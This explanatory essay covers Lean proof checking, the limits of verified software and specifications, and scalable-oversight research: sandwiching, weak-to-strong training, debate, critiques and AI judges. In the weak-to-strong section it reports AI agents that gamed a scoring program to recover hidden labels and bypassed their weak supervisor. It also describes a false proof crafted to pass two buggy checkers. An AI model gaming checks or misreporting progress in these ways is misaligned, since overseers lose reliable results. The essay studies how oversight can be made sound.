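A human or an AI may find a Lean proof by any method. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows, by one of a few fixed rules, from definitions, earlier results or axioms (statements accepted without proof). If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a complete proof in one line:

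`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement comes before the sign ":=" and the proof comes after it. The proof, "rfl", stands for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. To see whether the rule applies, the kernel works out both sides from their definitions. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation *S*, which gives the next number, so 2 is *S*(*S*(0)). Two rules define addition: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + *S*(*m*) = *S*(*n* + *m*). Therefore

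2 + 2 = 2 + *S*(*S*(0)) = *S*(2 + *S*(0)) = *S*(*S*(2 + 0)) = *S*(*S*(2)),

which is 4. The two sides match, so the kernel accepts the proof. It would reject the same proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

A short proof can also cover infinitely many cases. To prove that 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n*, an author first shows that 0 + 0 = 0, which is an instance of the first rule. The author then shows that if 0 + *k* = *k*, the same holds for the next number, *S*(*k*). The second rule turns 0 + *S*(*k*) into *S*(0 + *k*), which equals *S*(*k*) by assumption. The kernel checks both steps and the rule of induction that joins them. The result then holds for every number, including those too large for any computer to test, whereas passing many tests shows only that failures are probably rare.

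Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, was about 500,000 lines long and took people about 20 work-years to write (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to generate a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Certifying the Riemann proof

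Eight days before Alpöge's release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, listed four questions to ask about any such proof. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid?

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Compiling is not enough, because a Lean file can run programs, and a malicious one might tamper with compilation. The communities therefore also checked an export of the proof, a data file that cannot run anything. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives its size as about 62 gigabytes. A separately written kernel called nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

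The checkers also looked for hidden assumptions. Lean lets an author add any axiom, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A standard command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein ran it on the release's five theorems, which include the hypothesis and a generalisation of it. They depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One lets mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets them pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the last lets them group related objects and treat each group as a single object.

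The versions of the checker con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict on the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. An updated con-leche then accepted the proof. Stopping at unsupported input is a much safer way to fail than continuing to estimate a 99% chance of winning while losing, as KataGo did.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all of them accepted it. The new version adds little certainty because it reworks the same argument, but it makes the argument easier to study. Mathematicians could still be sure that the hypothesis is true well before they understand why. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof reduces it to thirteen other hypotheses, which the Lean code proves, but the guide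 proves none of them outright.

### Is it the right theorem?

No kernel can tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. A person has to read it.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …,

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Mathlib's version is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not a negative even number and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

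Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time to show what each does. Without the condition about even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The condition that *s* ≠ 1 would be redundant in ordinary mathematics, where ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's ζ has an arbitrary one there. David Loeffler, who wrote the definition with Michael Stoll, at first left this condition out, and two other mathematicians pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the omission would have made the formal hypothesis false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is about −0.977, so the omission would have been harmless.

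Xena gives a similar example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Mistakes of this kind come to light because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone had defined ζ to equal 1 everywhere, the Riemann hypothesis would follow at once, because ζ would have no zeros. Sonny built three small files with doctored definitions, and every kernel accepted them. Mathlib's definition of ζ is much safer. Experts have vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports that the same project proved a classical theorem about primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have prevented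 that proof.

The Riemann proof is unusually easy to supervise in this respect, because its five statements and their axioms take up only about twenty lines and rest on definitions that many people already use. The statement of another AI-generated proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the classification, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

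The formal proof can also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The theorem that Lean checked is still proved, but Lean has not checked the written argument, so the mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from that argument or reuse a step from it.

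### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you take any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you will always reach 1. The disproof passed both the kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains how. The kernel skipped a check on part of one kind of definition. The old nanoda made that check but skipped a different one, so it wrongly accepted some expressions. The false proof put one of those expressions in the part that the kernel didn't check.

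The two bugs were unrelated and would hardly ever have coincided by chance, but the proof was tailored to both, much as the cyclic adversary tailored its play to KataGo. Multiplying two checkers' error rates therefore gives a poor estimate of the risk when an opponent, or an AI under pressure to produce a proof, searches for something that both will accept. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because that part of its design was copied from the kernel. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* having not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

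Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug. The incident's implications for using several checkers were less clear. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, objects that there is no known case of a second checker catching a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher with a specialised AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. This is a good but incomplete answer to the objection, because those bugs were found by deliberate search and were not false proofs already in circulation.

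A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error, so its developer, Joachim Breitner, used AI to translate it into another programming language. The same bug is unlikely to affect the translated version, con-ron.

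Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, one of the main checkers of Claude's Riemann proof, and a proof that con-leche is correct. Relying on con-leche alone would be a serious weakness, but Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and nanoda, a checker by a different programmer, also accepted the Riemann proof.

Software outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof with reassuring blue ticks beside it. A fault in how Lean cuts up text caused this. The fault affected versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. This is another reason it was important to check the exported proof with separate programs.

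### A specification that is met and useless

When people verify software instead of a theorem, the specification takes the place of the formal statement, and it can be wrong in the same ways. Suppose a hospital wants a program for a pump that should give a patient 40 mg of a painkiller over 24 hours, and more than 10 mg in an hour is dangerous. Each row of this table adds a requirement to those above it:

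| Requirement added | A program that provably meets the specification so far |
|---|---|
| Never more than 10 mg in an hour | Give nothing |
| Exactly 40 mg in 24 hours | Give nothing for 20 hours, then 10 mg an hour for four |
| At least 1 mg every hour | Give 1 mg an hour for 22 hours, then 9 mg an hour for two |

Lowering the maximum to 2 mg an hour would force the pump to spread the dose fairly evenly, but then a doctor could not order a larger dose for a patient in severe pain. No rule about the rate helps if a nurse has loaded the wrong drug.

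A human programmer would not write a pump program that does nothing, because they would know what the pump is for. An AI that is rewarded for producing any program with a valid proof might well write one, since it is very easy to verify. The supervisor therefore has to think of bad programs that the specification would allow. This requires knowledge of pumps and patients, which a nurse may have even if they cannot read the proof.

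*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing a model of the system. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells such services, but the Riemann proof fits their argument. Checking its 17 million lines took a day, while experts had vetted the definitions over several years.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

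Faulty software can do much more harm than a false theorem. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely tested open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the work. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the proofs cover the libraries' compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out. They would therefore catch an error by the compiler, the program that translates source code into those instructions.

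The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the project's existing tests into specifications and proved that no input below a set size could make the test programs crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

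Attempting the proofs also exposed errors. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, and prepared fixes. In libexpat, a library for reading a common file format, certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory set aside for them. Attackers often exploit such errors to take control of a computer.

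The guarantee covers 239 test programs, not every use of the 123 libraries. Each program uses a library in a particular way and does one thing at a time, so the guarantee may not hold for a program that calls the same library differently, gives it a larger file or runs several tasks at once. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of the operating system and of a RISC-V processor, a type much less common than the x86 chips in most personal computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an end-to-end proof for a program on x86, so the restriction to RISC-V is probably temporary.

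A more lasting limit is that a program can be wrong without crashing. A library that accepts forged security certificates, or one that decodes every medical image as a black square, could satisfy a no-crash specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these errors logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Similarly, if Claude had stopped a crash by making a library refuse some valid files, the no-crash proof would still have succeeded, and only other tests or someone reading the code would have revealed the bad repair.

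In a stronger result, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published standard for its format. This was possible because engineers had already written down exactly what the output should be, which no one has done for reading mammograms.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least gives a sound bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. People would need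 to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI itself.

The analysis of aircraft collision avoidance is a small example. Its world model covers the motion of two aircraft and the pilot's response, and its specification is a minimum distance between them. Whether the safety proof succeeded depended on the pilot response time assumed in the model.

Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, not the world. A strong guarantee about a drug's effects, for example, would need accurate measurements of the patient and a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists. The same problem arises in the other cases. Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere but not its exact state, and radiologists cannot define cancer's appearance as a formula over the pixels of a mammogram.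 In war, a proof that every planned strike hits only listed military sites would still be valid even if the list was out of date, as it may have been at Minab.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. Their world model can be imperfect, because it can allow for ignorance by giving ranges or probabilities instead of single values. A proof then has to hold for everything within them. The specification need not capture everything people value, as long as it rules out the worst outcomes. If observations begin to fall outside the model, a monitor can hand control to a fallback. Every judgement that a system is safe depends on assumptions, and in this approach they are at least written down where others can challenge them.

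This reply is convincing for the painkiller pump. Nobody can specify good pain relief, but a pharmacist can set a maximum dose, and the pump can measure what it delivers and usually stop safely for long enough to call a nurse. The reply is less convincing for breast screening, where the worst outcome is a missed cancer and the specification would have to identify which images show one. Wide ranges do not solve this problem. If a model allows every plausible reading of an unclear mammogram, the only safe action is to recall the woman, and a programme that recalled everyone would be as useless as a pump that gives no painkiller.

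The monitor has a similar weakness. It can detect departures from the model only in what it measures. It would flag a patient's pulse outside the expected range, but it could not detect from an old entry in a target list that the building has become a school.

The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme led by Dalrymple to develop the approach. But the most striking results since the proposal have come from general-purpose models such as Claude, and they mainly concern the verifier. Proofs that would have taken experts years now take days, which removes what looked like a major obstacle in 2024. The library proofs could use a ready-made world model, because engineers design processors to follow a written set of instructions. A power grid comes fairly close to having such a model, since its operators know the physics and already enforce numerical limits on voltage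 and frequency. For a hospital or a battlefield, someone would still have to supply the model and the specification, and faster proofs do little to help with either.

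## Experiments with supervisors weaker than the model

Most tasks have no checker as dependable as the kernel that verifies a proof. When a model gives medical advice or designs an experiment, the person who has to judge the result may know less than the model. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers start practising on this problem with existing models. They would pick a "narrowly superhuman" model, one that seemed to know more about a subject than the people using it, and look for ways to make full use of what it knew.

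Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had learned from a lot of text about illness and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on an internet forum. But it was trained to continue text plausibly, so it might answer a question about symptoms the way a random forum user would. Cotra's standard for "superhuman" was low, since a model only had to outdo some group of ordinary people, not experts. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write down an exact score to train on, so she was less interested in Go programs, which can be trained on the result of each game.

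### Sandwiching

Weak supervisors cannot tell whether their supervision has worked. Cotra's solution was to "sandwich" the model between two groups, people who are less capable than the model and experts who are more capable. The less capable group supervises the model, with whatever help researchers can devise, and the experts grade the result. For example, people who cannot program might train a model to write code, which software engineers then assess. The experts must not contribute to the training, so that a good grade shows the method works without them.

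Other models could help supervisors by explaining technical terms or summarising relevant research. Researchers could also split a problem into parts small enough for a non-expert to judge, or train the supervisors.

No human expert is better than a narrow superhuman system, so researchers can't sandwich it between weaker supervisors and stronger experts. They must instead test their methods on weaker models and hope that the methods still work on stronger ones. One reader of the proposal suggested creating weak supervisors artificially, by giving experts too little time or withholding facts from them. That makes experiments easier to arrange, but a rushed expert still has the right concepts, which a real weak supervisor may lack.

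### Objections to Cotra's proposal

One critic argued that a model trained on people's approval learns to produce outputs that look good to them, whether or not the outputs are good. The critic added that projects using this training would produce the most impressive demonstrations, because the investors and engineers watching would also favor outputs that look good. They saw an 80% chance that sandwiching would need a major conceptual advance, and compared it to a business owner asking a lawyer to draft a contract. People have faced that problem for centuries, yet an owner who knows the law still gets a better contract. Cotra agreed about the danger, but replied that few people had worked on the problem with AI, so nobody knew how hard it was. Sandwiching also exposes this failure, because an expert can notice when an answer only looks good.

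Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, objected that the proposal treated the model as a black box. He would rather have researchers find GPT-3's medical knowledge among its billions of parameters than try to draw it out from outside. He also doubted that a method that worked on a weak model would work on a much stronger one. Cotra was interested in looking inside models, but doubted that the existing tools would work when a model used concepts that people lack. Even so, Yudkowsky was more favourable to the proposal than she had expected.

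His colleague Evan Hubinger expected researchers to spend most of their time on engineering specific to medicine or law, and to learn little that applied elsewhere. He preferred to work directly on getting models to answer honestly. Cotra replied that this goal would lead researchers to correct mistakes that people could easily spot, but the important cases are those where the model knows more than people do. Hubinger found this fairly persuasive.

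Another reader pointed out that sandwiching requires experts whose verdict people accept. Medicine has them, but moral questions do not.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, many of which it got wrong. They trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers to find its ceiling.

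The student might simply learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. But a strong model may already understand the task, in which case the labels only need to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

With a supervisor score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student scored the same as its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

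On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models when it learned from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding GPT-4 for making confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, training in stages worked best, with the small model training a slightly larger one, which then trained an even larger one.

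The results were particularly poor for reward models, which are trained to predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. Companies use reward models to train chatbots, so this was the most practically important of the three tests. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the research, reports that the confidence method did not work on this task. No method worked consistently across all the tasks.

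Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman system. First, the student was trained on human writing and probably learned little about how a small model makes mistakes, whereas a future model might predict human mistakes so well that copying them is the easiest way to match human labels. Second, the student's training data included many examples of people doing these tasks well. Nobody has written examples of superhuman work, so a model's knowledge of how to do it may be harder to draw out.

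The PGR also averages over all errors, so it could hide a catastrophic one. A supervisor's mistakes may follow a rule, which makes them easier for a student to copy than random errors. If a weak supervisor labels every small, faint tumour as harmless, the student may learn to do the same. The student could still have a high PGR if such tumours are rare. Training it to be more confident would not necessarily correct the mistake, and might make it harder to notice.

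### AI agents work on the same problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2026 whether AI agents could find better training methods (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a small model as the supervisor and a model about eight times larger as the student. The student again had to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

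The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they worked a combined 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones. Even so, a score of 0.97 means the student did almost as well as it could have with correct labels, on a task where Burns and colleagues had struggled.

Several of the agents' methods checked whether the student's answers were consistent. One, with a PGR of 0.93, favoured predictions that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted how the student already grouped similar examples. These methods work when the student's own understanding is good, but a student that is consistently wrong would pass the same checks.

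Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to judging the correctness of solutions to maths and programming problems. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on maths. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much worse for code. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production systems. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge.

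The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, so they found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. On the programming task, some bypassed the weak supervisor by running the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Because the agents could check their scores without limit, the 0.97 is probably somewhat optimistic. The best method's success on maths and code is better evidence that it works. The episode is also an example of weak supervision, because anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the cheating agents were making excellent progress.

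All these studies had correct answers with which to calculate a PGR. A supervisor whose system is better than every expert may have none.

### People who consult a model that is usually right

In the first well-known sandwiching experiment with people, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy helps only while people know things the model does not, which becomes rarer as models improve.

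Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions on medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants knew the subjects. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who always agreed with it would score 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions on their own and then talked to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they did better on the questions the model got wrong. This result matters more for preventing catastrophic errors, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

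The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to find errors. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. This group scored 73%, and the other group scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of those questions likely to be useful.

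Ten more people did the research without any AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered good researchers' scores, but the two high scores show that the questions were not impossible for a non-expert.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. People may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the model's reasoning.

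This could have happened with one of the Lojban questions, which was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in only one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Someone who confirmed that the opening words meant "at the funeral" would have learned nothing about which option was right, but might still have trusted the model more.

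Both models are now old. A newer model might be better at showing people its weaknesses, but people would also have more reason to trust it. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who simply consulted a modern frontier model.

### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, so that the judge would not need to solve the problem. If one debater claims that a contract allows early termination, the other can point to the clause that forbids it, so the judge has to read one clause instead of the whole contract.

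Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who use AI are usually in this position, since they have one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. In an earlier experiment with people as consultants, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can bring back to the judge's attention.

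The largest recent comparison is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 507 people to judge claims about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Language models also served as judges.

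| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but consultancy did not. A score of 57.6% is still poor, since guessing would be right half the time. Part of the improvement may also reflect the debate group's unusually low starting point. Accuracy on a related claim, asked about after the debate, rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that could easily be due to chance.

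The comparison with consultancy also favors debate more than real use would. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong side half the time, whereas a real adviser normally gives the answer it thinks is right. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were weaker than the debaters, were right about 85% of the time before they read any debate. People would probably have done much better by accepting either model's answer than by judging a debate. Carro and colleagues show that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but not that it is better than trusting a good model.

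### Critiques

A method that needs less computation is to have one model critique another's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic assessed it and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The test was fairer than those in many earlier studies because no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

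Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In terms of the arithmetic of review, *d* rose without a matching rise in *f*. The critic often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the proposed program would fail. Letting the two models keep arguing after the first critique made no measurable difference.

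Critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where the critic did not help, judges checked much less once they had a critique to read. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but it suggests testing for both conditions before relying on any critic.

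Earlier studies cited by Elasky and colleagues found that model-written critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code. But the critiques sometimes describe problems that don't exist, and a person who cannot check them may reject a good answer.

### Specialists who only rule things out

Some problems span so many fields that no expert can judge the whole answer, but each expert can rule out some answers in their own field. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements.

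Suppose a system assigns each patient's illness to one of four fields: heart, lungs, digestion or nerves. For each patient, the researchers pick one of four specialists at random and ask only whether the illness belongs to that specialist's field. The specialists answer "no" for 1,000 patients, and for 100 of these the system had chosen the field that the specialist ruled out. Those 100 answers are certainly wrong. But each patient has three wrong fields and the specialist rules out only one, so this method catches about a third of the errors. The system therefore made about 300 errors on the 1,000 patients, and its accuracy is about 70%.

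In general, with *K* options, if the system avoids the ruled-out option in a share *q* of cases, its accuracy is

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Here *K* is 4 and *q* is 0.9, so *A* is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 0.7.

The estimate is less precise than one based on full diagnoses, and matching that precision in this example takes nearly four times as many judgements. The problem gets worse with more options, because ruling out one of many gives little information. On a set of medical abstracts, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% that ordinary labels gave. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, the method's estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels.

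Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists' answers from known labels, so the specialists in these tests, unlike real ones, never made mistakes. If each specialist wrongly said "not mine" about one in ten of the patients who do belong to their field, a system that is right 70% of the time would appear to be right only about 64% of the time. Illnesses outside the four fields would need their own option and a specialist to judge it.

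This method is better suited to deciding whether to use a system than to supervising it in use. It estimates that there were 300 errors but identifies only 100 of them, so the patients affected by the other 200 would still get the wrong treatment.

### Wider gaps and shared errors

In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Elasky and colleagues report that debate was the most successful at a given gap in ability, but that success fell in all four games as the stronger model improved. Recchia and colleagues note that the debates used questions of fixed difficulty, so better judges may have done well because they knew the answers rather than because they evaluated arguments better. The results may therefore be too optimistic about harder problems.

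Greater ability also makes a model more persuasive. In a 2024 study of consultancy by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. Those consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges' accuracy fell.

One response is to close the gap in small steps, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one, as in the chess experiment. But errors can build up along the chain. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. A chain with larger steps would need fewer of them, but each step would be more likely to fail.

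The models in such a chain may also share blind spots. The high correlations between language models' errors and the panel of nine judges that was worth only two suggest that adding more AI judges is a weak safeguard. Carro and colleagues also found this in debates when they tested groups of three to seven AI judges, with voting and with discussion. No arrangement significantly improved the group's accuracy. When all the judges in a discussion were alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, which is some reason to mix them.

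*Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare pairs of research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their verdicts could depend on which proposal came first. They favoured specific detail, clearly described procedures and conventional methods, even when these contained the flaw. If the model that writes a proposal shares these preferences, they may lead it to make a mistake and lead the reviewing model to approve it. Cotra's critic had worried that human judges would reward work that only looks good, and replacing them with AI judges does not remove that risk.

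Real proposals would be harder to review than these, because they may have several flaws and there is no sound version to compare them with.

### What companies use in 2026

None of these methods is established practice at AI companies. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. A company might use debate without disclosing it, but there is no public record for judging how well it works. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safety methods for AI agents, states that it is too early to rank debate against its alternatives. One alternative, scoring each step of a model's reasoning, has done well in mathematics, where a supervisor can check the steps, but much of what agents do cannot be checked that way.

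Companies instead train models on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as by running code, and use ratings from human experts and other models for the rest. They also have people review AI's work, but this is becoming harder to sustain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code was growing while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. One OpenAI researcher said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

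Cotra and others had expected people to lose control of quality when AI's work became too difficult to understand. Bodkin and colleagues argue that people may lose track of that work much sooner, because there is too much of it. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without help from AI. If they cannot, development would stop until they can.

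This would discourage people from approving work they have not read. It would be less suitable for work that no one can understand but that has a strong independent check. A strict version would have blocked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unless the auditors accepted an explanation of what the proof established and how the kernel had checked it.

### What a test in a critical domain would need

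A useful test would compare any new method with following the system's advice. Many published experiments compare debate with an adviser that is wrong half the time, but a hospital would not use such an unreliable adviser. Recchia and colleagues recommend using an adviser that gives its own best answer and telling the supervisor what that answer is, because in practice supervisors usually know or can guess it. The supervisors should also be people who do the job, not anonymous online workers.

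The test also needs a source of correct answers. When no expert is better than the system, researchers can use old cases whose outcomes are known, such as past storms or mammograms. These cases must not be in the system's training data, and the method must not depend on their outcomes, just as Cotra's experts had to stay out of the training.

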